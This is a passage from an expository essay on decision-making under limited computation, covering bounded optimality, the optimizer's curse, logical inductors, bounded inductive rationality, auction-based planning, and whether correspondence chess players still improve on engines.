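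Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as the standard. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment. They show how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. Because the standard applies to the whole program, a bounded-optimal agent may still take individual actions that somebody could improve.

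Suppose a city's machine can run either of two programs for designing bridges. The quick program considers only familiar designs. The thorough program also considers strange designs, which delays every bridge at a cost of £2 million but saves £15 million on one bridge in ten. The average saving is £1.5 million, so the quick program is better by an average of £500,000 a bridge. If these are the only two programs, the quick one is bounded-optimal. An engineer who knows the local estuary notices that the bridge planned there is one of those for which a strange design would save £15 million. He is right, so the quick program is not instrumentally efficient relative to him, but the city would still lose money on average if it installed the thorough program.

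The engineer has an advantage because he can comment on one bridge and say nothing about the other nine, while a program needs a policy for all ten. If some program could recognise the unusual sites with little computation, the quick program would no longer be bounded-optimal, and we could reasonably expect a very capable agent to be running something like the better program. But even the best program for a machine may do worse than an observer who has more time, or who was given the relevant facts without having to work them out.

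### Why the winning estimate disappoints

Suppose the best option is on the list and the agent can estimate the value of everything on it. Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still lead to predictable errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an option chosen this way will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Take three options that are all truly worth 0. The agent's estimate of each is off by an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can work out how high the highest estimate will be on average. For any three numbers, the gap between the highest and the lowest is half the sum of the gaps between the three pairs. (With 1, 4 and 6, the gaps are 3, 2 and 5, and half of 10 is 5.) The average gap between two such errors is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so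 the average gap between the highest and the lowest estimate is

½ × 3 × 2/√π = 3/√π ≈ 1.69

Errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so the highest estimate is on average above zero by half the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The agent expects to gain 0.85 from its choice but on average gains nothing.

The curse gets worse as the list gets longer. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2. With a million, it averages nearly 5. An agent that lengthens its list to avoid missing a good option also gives itself more chances to overestimate a bad one and choose it.

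When the options' true values differ, the best option more often has the highest estimate, and the curse shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested, since that paper relied on a faulty simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The table gives their figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
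|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

An option can turn out worse than its estimate and still have been the right choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent knows nothing else that separates the options, correcting for the curse lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the ranking. Estimating the winner's value is therefore a different problem from picking the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, makes a similar distinction and shows that the best correction depends on the decision maker's objective.

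The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the agent wants to cut the cost of the estuary bridge. Past changes of this kind have saved £5 million on average, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of £2 million). Option A is a shallower foundation. The agent estimates that it would save £10 million, with an error variance of 1, because engineers understand foundations well. Option B is a new type of cable. The agent estimates that it would save £12 million, with an error variance of 16, because hardly anyone has used it.

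The Bayesian correction, which Smith and Winkler recommend, moves each estimate towards the past average. An estimate keeps a share of its distance from that average equal to the variance of the true savings divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Option A keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and option B keeps 4/(4 + 16), or 20%:

A: 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 9

B: 5 + 0.2 × (12 − 5) = 6.4

So option A is better by £2.6 million, and an agent that chose by the raw estimates would have picked the wrong one.

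### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The raw estimate for option B may be unbiased in the ordinary statistical sense. If a change would save £6 million, and the agent estimated it many times with fresh errors, the estimates would average £6 million. That is, E(a | X) = X, where X is the true saving and a is the estimate. But a decision-maker knows a but not X, and needs the average of X given a. Among changes of this kind that the agent estimates will save £12 million, with errors this large, the average true saving is £6.4 million.

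Epistemic efficiency requires the second kind of accuracy. An engineer who knows about the past savings can predict that the £12 million estimate is £5.6 million too high, so it isn't efficient relative to him. An estimate of £6.4 million would be. An agent whose estimates are epistemically efficient relative to the engineer has therefore already made this correction. Even if he has heard all its estimates and knows which is highest, he has no reason to expect the result to fall short of that estimate, because the estimates are efficient given that knowledge too.

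The optimiser's curse therefore does not undermine the argument that good estimates lead to the best choice if the observer cannot predict any error in the estimates. But it seriously undermines a weaker version that assumes only that the estimates are right on average for each option.

Correcting the estimates properly takes more than arithmetic, because the agent has to know how much true savings vary. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which estimates this from a whole group of options. For instance, if estimates with an error variance of 1 have a total variance of 5 across many past changes, the true savings probably have a variance of about 4. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions an independent article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that used the same approach.

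*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that an agent only partly escapes the curse if it assumes that true values vary more than they do. If the agent had put the variance of past savings at 64, its corrected figures would have been about £9.9 million for A and £10.6 million for B, and it would have chosen the cable after all.

### Accurate except where it matters

The agent's estimates don't have to be free of predictable error everywhere. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) draws on work showing that a decision maker has no swap regret if, for each action, the forecasts are right on average over the occasions when they lead to that action. This condition is weaker than full calibration, but an agent can easily fail to meet it because it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

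Suppose a model predicts refugees' chances of finding work in each of several cities, and officials sent only 10 of the last 10,000 refugees to one remote city. The true chance of finding work there is 30%, but the model, which fits the other cities well, puts it at 80%. Because so few refugees went there, this mistake adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average error over the past cases. If 80% is the highest prediction for each of the next 500 refugees, a program that sends each refugee wherever the model predicts the best chance will send them all to the remote city. The model predicts that 400 of them will find work, but only about 150 will.

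*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested this problem with a realistic simulation of refugee placement, designed so that no way of assigning refugees to cities could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the placements and to estimate how well they will work, estimated that employment would rise by around 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

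The simulation shows that the standard method could have reported gains as large as those in the real studies even if there were none. It doesn't show that the studies' gains were imaginary. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of the studies produced new estimates that don't rely on such a model. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on the standard method. Some defended it by saying that their models were accurate, stable and well calibrated, but Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gains can be arbitrarily large even when all of that is true.

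Their preferred check needs no model of what would have happened. If past officials assigned refugees at random, an analyst can look at just the refugees whose official happened to choose the same city as the program, and count how many found work. With many cities there will be few such cases, so the result may be very imprecise. If officials never sent a refugee to the city the program chooses, there will be no such cases.

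## Learning when untried actions give no feedback

Officials who send a refugee to one city never find out whether he would have got a job in another. Forecasting is different, because if a thousand people forecast tomorrow's rain, we can score all of them once we see the weather, including those whose forecasts nobody used. But when an agent that knows a thousand ways to lay a foundation lays one, it learns only how well the method it used worked.

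Markets reach good prices because traders get the same kind of feedback as forecasters. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced finds out whether he was right, whatever anyone else did. But an agent that wrongly thinks an arch would be expensive, and so never builds one, may never find out that it is wrong.

### What it costs to see only one result

The simplest kind of regret is how much more a learner would have earned by using the best candidate on its list from the start. Suppose there are N candidates and T rounds, and each round pays between 0 and 1. If the learner sees what every candidate would have earned, it can shift towards those with the best records. A standard bound says its expected regret need not exceed

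√(½ × T × ln N)

If it sees only the reward of the candidate it chose, the best guarantee any method can offer is of the order of

√(N × T)

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 rounds, except in the last row. The figures in the right-hand column are only rough.

| | Learner sees every candidate's result | Learner sees only the chosen candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret with 1,000 candidates | 186 | about 3,000 |
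| Total regret with 2,000 candidates | 195 | about 4,500 |
| Rounds until average regret falls to 0.01, with 1,000 candidates | about 35,000 | about 10 million |

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, a learner that sees one result at a time can try each candidate only ten times. If a candidate succeeds about half the time, its measured success rate will typically be off by 16 percentage points after ten tries, compared with half a point after 10,000. As the second row shows, extra candidates make learning only slightly harder for a forecaster, but much harder for a learner that has to try them.

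These bounds describe the worst case, in which one candidate's results reveal nothing about the others. An engineer who watches one arch settle into clay learns something about other arches, and a very capable agent would presumably learn much more. But its conclusions about arches it hasn't built would still be untested estimates.

The bounds also assume that the same candidates are available in every round, whatever the learner did before. This holds for forecasting the weather, since a wrong forecast on Monday doesn't prevent a forecast on Tuesday, but some actions close off later options. For example, a firm might have to choose between two contracts, one paying 1 a round and the other paying nothing, without knowing which is which. If its choice binds it for 10,000 rounds, it will earn on average 5,000 less than the better contract would have paid, however fast it learns, because it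 can't switch after signing.

### A market inside one reasoner

To see how missing feedback affects an agent guided by efficient prices, we need an example of such an agent. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) showed in *Logical Induction* how to build a single reasoner whose beliefs work like prices. They wanted to know what good reasoning looks like for someone who knows the rules of mathematics but has no time to work out all their consequences.

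One of their examples is whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The answer is fixed and a computer could find it, but 10% seems a sensible probability until somebody does the calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow 10%, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the reasoner would have to be as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2.

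Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders are programs that look at the prices and buy shares from the reasoner or sell shares to it. A slow process proves one theorem after another, which gradually shows what the shares are worth.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as a reasoner that cannot be exploited by any trader that computes its trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

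Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for every distant digit of π. A trader could start with $10 and repeatedly bet 1% of its money on these shares, waiting for somebody to calculate each digit before betting again. One digit in ten is a 7, so each stake would double on average. The trader's money would grow without limit, while its losses could never exceed $10. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents. Similarly, if a statement's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so every price must eventually settle.

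Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. The standard is price efficiency for a single reasoner, relative to all traders that run in polynomial time. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes it as a precise formulation of the efficient-market hypothesis.

The logical induction criterion is weaker than Fama's condition, which rules out any expected excess gain. A logical inductor only has to prevent unlimited gains, so a trader might make a million dollars from its early mistakes as long as the trader's total profit stayed limited. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that they have only poor bounds on how fast it learns, and that it doesn't make decisions.

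### Five dollars instead of ten

An obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to take the action it estimates will bring the most. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can fail badly. Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if the inductor's estimate for that action is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. This agent can end up taking the $5 every time.

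1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to change these prices much.
2. The agent compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
3. The trader's bets on the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
4. The market cancels the bets on the $10, as a decision market does with a rejected option, because the agent didn't take it.
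5. The trader still has all its money, so it does the same thing in the next round.

A trader that knew the price was wrong couldn't profit by correcting it either. It could pay almost nothing for the claim that the $10 is worth $10, but the market would cancel that bet too.

Anyone who recognizes the $10 can predict that its estimate is $10 too low, so the estimate isn't epistemically efficient relative to them. It can stay wrong because, as with the overpriced houses in Yudkowsky's example, no trader can profit from correcting it. The $10 example shows that trading may never produce good estimates of the actions an agent doesn't take, not that an agent with good estimates of every action would choose badly.

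The rich, perverse trader is a worst case. Sam Eisenstat, replying to a reader of the post, said researchers often consider worst cases because it is hard to analyse exactly how logical inductors behave. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but he called that a difficult question. The reader had suggested giving money to traders who would bet that each action had at least a small chance of happening. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't help, because the perverse trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

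### Exploring

The usual fix is therefore to make the agent sometimes take the untried action. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $10 whenever the inductor's probability that it will do so falls below a small threshold, such as 1%. It does the same for the $5, and otherwise compares the estimates as before. If the trader's bets push the probability of taking the $5 close to 1, the agent takes the $10 and the trader loses those bets. Garrabrant says that this agent learns to take the $10 in all but about 1% of rounds. It gets $5 less in the others, an average loss of about 5 cents per round over all rounds.

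Exploring does little harm when the worst outcome is $5. Garrabrant's first objection is that it could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with one ruinous option, and takes that option 0.1% of the time. Its chance of avoiding ruin throughout is about one in 22,000. It could explore less and less often, for example by taking the ruinous option with probability 1/n at decision n. Over 10,000 decisions it would still take that option about ten times on average, and taking it once is enough to ruin it.

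His second objection is that an action may have different effects when taken as an experiment than when taken as a policy. Suppose the agent gets whatever it takes, plus $100 times the probability the inductor assigned to its taking the $5. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change that probability.

| | Agent takes the $5 | Agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
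| Inductor is 99% sure of the $5 | $104 | $109 |
| Inductor is 1% sure of the $5 | $6 | $11 |

In both rows the agent gets $5 more by taking the $10, so exploration teaches it to take the $10. The inductor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $11 a round when it could have had about $104. The agent correctly measured the effect of taking the $10 when the inductor didn't expect it, but it needed to know the effect of taking the $10 regularly. A shop that raises its prices on random days has the same problem, because it learns how customers react to a price they didn't expect.

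Two commenters replied that the original example doesn't need exploration, because an agent that can prove things can prove that taking the $10 will bring it $10. Eisenstat said that a logical inductor would solve the problem if its prices always obeyed elementary logic and it gave probability 1 to anything already proved, since no trader could then push the estimate for the $10 down to zero. But he added that the example was only meant to illustrate decisions in which the agent can't prove what an action would bring with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience. He thought those would need new ideas. Building a bridge is one such decision, since nobody can prove what an arch on clay will cost.

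### Testing every rival that promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids bets on untaken actions. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option from a finite list, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify what reward the other options would have given.

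The agent's rivals are a class of policies, which might be all programs below a certain size or all programs that run within a certain time. In every round, each rival recommends an option and predicts the reward that option will bring. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a_t is its estimate in round t and r_t is its reward, then

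(1/T) × Σ (a_t − r_t)

must have a limit of zero or less as the number of rounds T grows. (If the average doesn't settle down, its highest values must still come down to zero or below.)

**Coverage.** Suppose a rival promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have tested that rival by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M. If h_t is the rival's promise, its record on those tests is

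Σ (r_t − h_t), added up over the rounds in M

and at the rounds in which the agent turns the rival down, this record must fall without limit. So the agent may keep rejecting a rival that promises more only if it keeps trying the rival's advice and the advice keeps falling short.

In the $5 and $10 example, let $10 be a reward of 1 and $5 a reward of 0.5. One rival always recommends the $10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent tests this rival, it receives exactly 1, so the rival's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject the rival only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate has to be at least 1, and since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn 1 on average. The trader that said the $10 was worthless has no influence here, because predicting a low reward doesn't stop the agent from trying an option that another rival recommends.

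The theory's main example again uses digits of π. In each round the agent can take a known amount x or a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 and which the agent has no time to calculate. Suppose x is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even ones. The agent should take the digit when x is 0.3 and the known amount when x is 0.7, earning an average of 0.6 per round. Always taking x, or always taking the digit, would earn an average of 0.5.

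The first condition alone doesn't make the agent choose well, since the agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. But one rival always recommends x, promises x and keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x in every round. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this rival will yield 0.5 on average, and the rival's record will keep rising. Other rivals promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimate must also get as close to 0.5 as we like. The agent's estimate must therefore be about 0.5 in odd rounds and at least 0.7 in even ones. To avoid overestimating, it has to earn that much, which requires taking the better option in nearly every round.

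Without the promises, an agent could follow whichever policy had earned the most when tested. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that biased tests could then justify bad behaviour. Suppose the agent tries a policy of always taking the largest amount only in rounds where every amount is small, and tries a worse policy in rounds where the amounts are large. The worse policy will have the better average. With promises, each policy must predict its own reward. The policy that takes the largest amount will predict small rewards in the rounds with small amounts and get exactly what it predicted, so its low earnings there won't count against it.

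### What the agent is guaranteed

If, in each round, a program can quickly identify an option that verifiably pays at least a certain amount, a BRIA will earn at least that much on average in the long run. The same holds for options with random payoffs and a known average, and for fixed payoffs that nobody could predict in the time available. An agent with these guarantees can't lose for ever to somebody who exploits its mistakes, as long as it can always walk away with a sure amount.

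The guarantees are looser when two such agents play a game against each other. Each will get at least the most it could secure by picking one move, whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle close to any pattern of play that gives both more than this minimum, so they might or might not learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

The proof that BRIAs exist uses an auction. In each round, each rival bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A rival that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.5 every time it wins, and soon can't afford a winning bid. Every rival also gets a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance.

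Such an agent needs slightly more computing time than the rivals it covers. If a rival could run the agent's program, it could always recommend an option the agent was about to pass over and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test these promises, so it could never justify rejecting them.

### A class of observers

The BRIA criterion can be read as instrumental efficiency relative to a class of observers, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't put it that way. On this reading, each rival policy is an observer who keeps claiming he could do better, and the agent may go on ignoring him only if it has tried his advice and gotten less than he promised. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count this criterion, too, as a precise form of the efficient-market hypothesis. If so, there is a market-like result about actions, though the market is an auction.

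The BRIA criterion guarantees less than Yudkowsky's definition requires, because the agent may reject any rival a finite number of times without giving a reason. So if an engineer is right about the estuary bridge but has nothing to say about any other decision, the agent can ignore him, build the wrong bridge and still be a BRIA.

An observer can also recommend a better plan but be wrong about its value. If the agent earns 0.5 a round and the observer's plan would earn 0.6, but the observer keeps promising 0.9, the agent may reject the observer forever. The class therefore has to include an observer who recommends the same plan and promises only what it will earn. A class of all programs that run within a certain time includes such an observer if one of those programs can work out what to promise.

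Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately don't require the agent to have low regret. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. When the agent takes A, an onlooker can truthfully say that B would have paid 1, but an agent that followed this advice would get nothing. A BRIA learns to take A, which is the best it can do, even though its regret is then 0.5 in every round.

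In another of their examples, minimising regret lowers the agent's earnings. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A, which pays ¼ + p/2. Option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns ¾ and has a regret of ¼, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B has no regret but earns only ¼. So to tell whether a plan would have been an improvement, we have to ask what the agent would have earned if it had been the kind of agent that follows that plan, not just compare what A and B paid on the day.

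The guarantees also hold only in the long run, which can be very long. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one allowance that gives rival number i 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the agent is following a policy that bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, and that rival number 100 would earn 0.6. The rival needs just over 0.5 to win the auction, but its allowance adds up to about 0.001 over the first 10,000 rounds. Saving enough would take around 10²¹⁷¹ rounds.

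An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would shorten the wait to about 6 million rounds, but it would hand out about 327 in total over the first 10,000 rounds, compared with 16 under the other allowance. The proof caps the agent's total overestimation only at the amount handed out, so rivals could waste more of the agent's time with false promises.

### Plans with more than one step

BRIAs learn to get the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. That is a serious limit for a planner, since some actions, such as building a bridge's towers, are useful only if later actions complete the project. Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote that auctions for combinations of decisions might extend the theory. In *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Sam Eisenstat look at what would go wrong.

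If bidders compete for one action at a time, one who plans to build a bridge can put up the towers and then lose the next auction to one who wants to dig a tunnel. The auctioneer could instead sell a whole sequence of actions for a lump sum, but must then decide whether the buyer has to sell if somebody offers more later. If the buyer can refuse, a bidder who starts out rich can buy control over long stretches of time and use the income to keep everybody else out. If the buyer has to sell, the later bidder may be what Gietelink Oldenziel and Eisenstat call a hyena.

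Suppose that on day 1 the agent can take an action whose reward depends on a coin flipped on day 2. On day 3 the agent receives 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, more than any alternative, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to 10 for a contract that entitles him to the reward. The hyena waits until day 2 and takes the contract if the coin lands heads, by offering slightly more than the sensible bidder paid. After tails, the hyena offers nothing, and the sensible bidder is left with the 5.

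We can work out how far his offer would fall. Let b be what he pays on day 1, and assume that he must sell to anybody who offers more than that. With heads he gets back about b, and with tails he gets 5, so he breaks even when

b = ½ × b + ½ × 5

which gives b = 5. He will therefore offer no more than 5 for something worth 10. If another action is certain to pay 6, it will win the auction and the agent will take it.

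Competition among later bidders would help. If two hyenas have seen the coin land heads, and both have enough money, they will bid against each other until the price reaches 15. The sensible bidder will then receive 15 or 5 with even odds, so he can safely offer 10 again. But if the second hyena has only 12 to spend, the price will stop at about 12, and the sensible bidder can offer only 8.5. Watching the coin may also cost something. A second hyena that expects the first to bid the price up to 15 would pay that cost and gain nothing, so it might stay away, and the sensible bidder would again offer only 5.

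Gietelink Oldenziel and Eisenstat suggest letting the bidder make his bids depend on the coin, so that nobody can buy him out cheaply after heads. He would then have to keep track of every event that might affect the reward, even though he only wanted to know its average. They also consider a separate prediction market that would give everybody good estimates. Its traders would need a reason to work on questions that matter to the decision, and if its prices influenced the decision too directly, the problem of the untaken $10 could return.

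Researchers were using auctions for long tasks long before BRIAs. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* traces the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to act. Holland's system could create money. Later designs kept the total amount of money fixed and enforced property rights, so that no bidder could profit from actions that didn't help the whole system.

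Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market that builds on this work. At each step, the highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next bidder. Suppose that laying a bridge's piers costs 3, building the towers costs 2, and hanging the deck brings in 10. The deck specialist will pay up to 10 for a bridge with towers, so the tower builder will pay up to 8 for one with piers, and the pier builder will pay up to 5 for the site. The sale prices thus pass the final reward back to the people who did the early work, without anyone having to understand the whole plan.

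They add a small rent on the current owner to discourage him from holding out for a better price. They also cite a proof that, if each winner pays the second-highest bid, an equilibrium among the bidders produces the best possible policy. The proof doesn't show that real bidders would reach that equilibrium, and the paper presents the design as an idea to explore. The hyena is still a threat because, after heads, the owner would receive 15 only if at least two bidders with enough money had seen the coin.

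Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has sketched a model that combines a prediction market with an auction. Traders inside one agent bet on what it will observe, bid for control of its actions over the next several steps, and vote on what it should value. They also pay for the computing they use. Buying several steps at once would protect a plan of that length from interruption, but the auctioneer would still have to decide whether the buyer could be forced to resell control. Ngo presents this as a rough toy model without guarantees.

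Outside auctions, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a result about an idealised learner that plans only one step ahead and predicts its own later behaviour to judge where that step would leave it. At first those predictions are of little use. Once the learner can predict that it will choose well at the next step, planning one step ahead amounts to planning two, and the horizon keeps growing in this way. Under some additional assumptions, its behaviour approaches that of a planner with an unlimited horizon.

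A planner with a fixed horizon can fail completely. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) simulated tasks in which planners had to build a chain of things before they could take a decisive measurement. A planner that looked five steps ahead, counting the measurement, succeeded with a chain of four and failed with a chain of five. The pattern held for every combination of horizon and chain length, in all five simulated worlds for each. Another planner, which gave credit for the new abilities each step would unlock, solved chains of every length.

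*A law of large numbers for predicting several steps ahead* (2025) also gives a guarantee for decisions whose effects die out. With high probability, a decision maker who follows the strategy that is best by his own probabilities will lose hardly more in total than he would have under any other strategy, provided each decision's effects end within a number of steps much smaller than the number of decisions he makes. A city's weekly orders of road salt easily meet this condition, but building a single bridge that will be used for a century does not.

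## Checking whether another plan was better, with chess and Go as the test

A claim of efficiency is harder to refute for a one-time decision, such as a city building a bridge, than for a repeated one, such as a city ordering road salt every week, because the repeated decision soon produces a long record to check rather than a single result.

### One counterexample or many

Suppose an agent's cost forecasts for bridges are 10% too low on average, and that costs also vary by about 30% for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A single 10% overrun doesn't show that the forecasts are biased, because an unbiased forecaster would often miss by more than that. The average error over n bridges is uncertain by about 30%/√n, so a critic needs 36 bridges to reduce the uncertainty to 5%, half the size of the bias. If the agent underestimates only bridges on clay, the critic needs 36 bridges on clay.

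A single better plan is enough to show that a plan could be improved. Suppose a program sends a van to 12 addresses by an 87 km route, and the driver finds an 81 km route to the same addresses. There are about 479 million orders in which he could visit them, so the shorter route may have been hard to find, but anybody can check it in a minute by adding up the distances. If the program's goal was to minimize distance, it was not instrumentally efficient relative to the driver.

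This check works because the goal is exact and luck plays no part. If the program was minimizing time and had data showing that lorries block the driver's road every morning, his 81 km route doesn't show that the program's plan could be improved. When luck matters, a rival plan can turn out better without having been the better choice. The arch in the bridge example would have been cheaper 55% of the time and was still the worse bet.

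For most plans, nobody tries the alternative. Once the city has built its cable-stayed bridge, the engineer and the agent can only compare arguments about whether an arch bridge would have been better.

Board games are a much cleaner test. The goal is to win, the rules are complete, and anybody can set up a position again and try the other move. A player who thinks a Go program should have moved elsewhere can have two copies of the program play on from each move. Suppose the player's move wins 55% of the games and the program's move wins 50%. After about 800 games from each, the five-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is probably not luck. This shows which move is better for players like that program, but except in simple positions, nobody knows what result a move leads to with perfect play.

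### Chess with engines allowed

By the mid-2010s, chess programs were far stronger than any human, but Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that their apparent mistakes could still be real ones. A grandmaster who claimed to have found a better move might be right, whereas investors would immediately dismiss someone who claimed to be able to predict share prices.

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation let them consult engines, books and databases. This makes correspondence chess a good test of whether people can still improve on engines. If they can, a player who sometimes overrules his engine should beat one who always plays its move.

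Some players used to manage this. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, the engines of the day recommended castling on move 21 because he would come out a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that his opponent could then block the dark squares permanently, which would make the extra pawn worthless. He moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won.

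In 2017 Edwards surprised the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seems to lose a piece, both at first glance and in a brief engine search. Four moves later White has a bishop sacrifice that wins. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed", so this game is evidence of what he and an engine could do together, unlike the rook move, which is evidence of what he could see that the engines missed.

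Finding a better move refutes the claim of efficiency only for that position. Suppose a grandmaster disagrees with an engine in 1,000 positions and is right in 20 of them. If he can't tell which 20, he should play the engine's move every time. Edwards could tell, because he recognized a type of position (a blockade that an extra pawn can't break) in which the engines were unreliable. A person who can identify such a type can improve on the engine in those positions, although the engine is better almost everywhere else.

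Then engines began to evaluate positions with neural networks, programs that learn from many examples. Edwards used these engines to check his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost all of them. He won his world title with two wins and 14 draws, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that one of the opponents he beat seems to have entered a move by mistake and the other forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 games of the final produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game but only drew it.

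Wins have since become even rarer. According to *ELO rating*, an anonymous discussion on the chess site Lichess, the 33rd final had 126 draws and no wins. The 34th began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, according to the federation's official *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

These draws show that players with engines almost never make a losing mistake, but not whether the human players contribute anything. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, an engine that never loses already gets the best possible result against a flawless opponent. A human could only help by creating positions that the opposing engine misplays.

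An easy way to test this would be to enter an engine with nobody to overrule it. In the discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, one commenter suggests matching Edwards's setup against an untouched engine operated by a novice. Another suggests having 100 players each play the three best engines, with the engines allowed up to two hours a move. A contributor on Lichess expects Stockfish, a leading engine, to draw every correspondence game with three minutes a move, but he knows nobody who could be bothered to try. None of the three reports a result.

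The Lichess contributors describe two recent games in which the human seems to have done harm. In one, the losing player chose a move outside his engine's top five suggestions. In the other, even a weak engine immediately flagged the losing move as a blunder. Two games picked by people arguing a point are weak evidence, and one contributor insists that engines still need human guidance in the opening. But if overruling the engine often helped, some players should be winning finals by doing it.

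### Positions that engines still get wrong

Edwards thinks that engines plan badly. In the game he tried so hard to win, against Sergey Osipov, the pawns were locked together and he wanted to force Osipov to push one pawn three squares. It took him 37 moves of shuffling pieces to force the first step. He believed he could force the second too, but that it would take more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

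Edwards says that no computer would have found his 37-move manoeuvre. A commenter answers that if a superhuman program wouldn't consider a sequence, the sequence must be worse than those it would consider. This is Yudkowsky's argument applied to chess, and here it seems too hasty. As another commenter replies, Stockfish can't look 30 moves ahead, so its failure to suggest a plan of that length is only weak evidence about the plan's quality. Edwards didn't win, though, so his manoeuvre is evidence that people can think of plans that engines miss, but not that those plans get better results.

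Human knowledge could also help when an engine scores several moves almost equally. Edwards (2023) wrote in *American Chess Magazine* that players would be daft to accept the top choice arbitrarily in such cases, and that they should study how grandmasters have played similar structures. This advice is sound because a little extra knowledge can be enough to decide between the moves, but the gain is usually small because the scores are so close.

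Anyone can check an engine's moves exactly in chess endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, because programmers have built tables that cover every such position. They worked backwards from the checkmates, marking each position as won, drawn or lost with perfect play. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is a mistake, whatever the engine's own evaluation.

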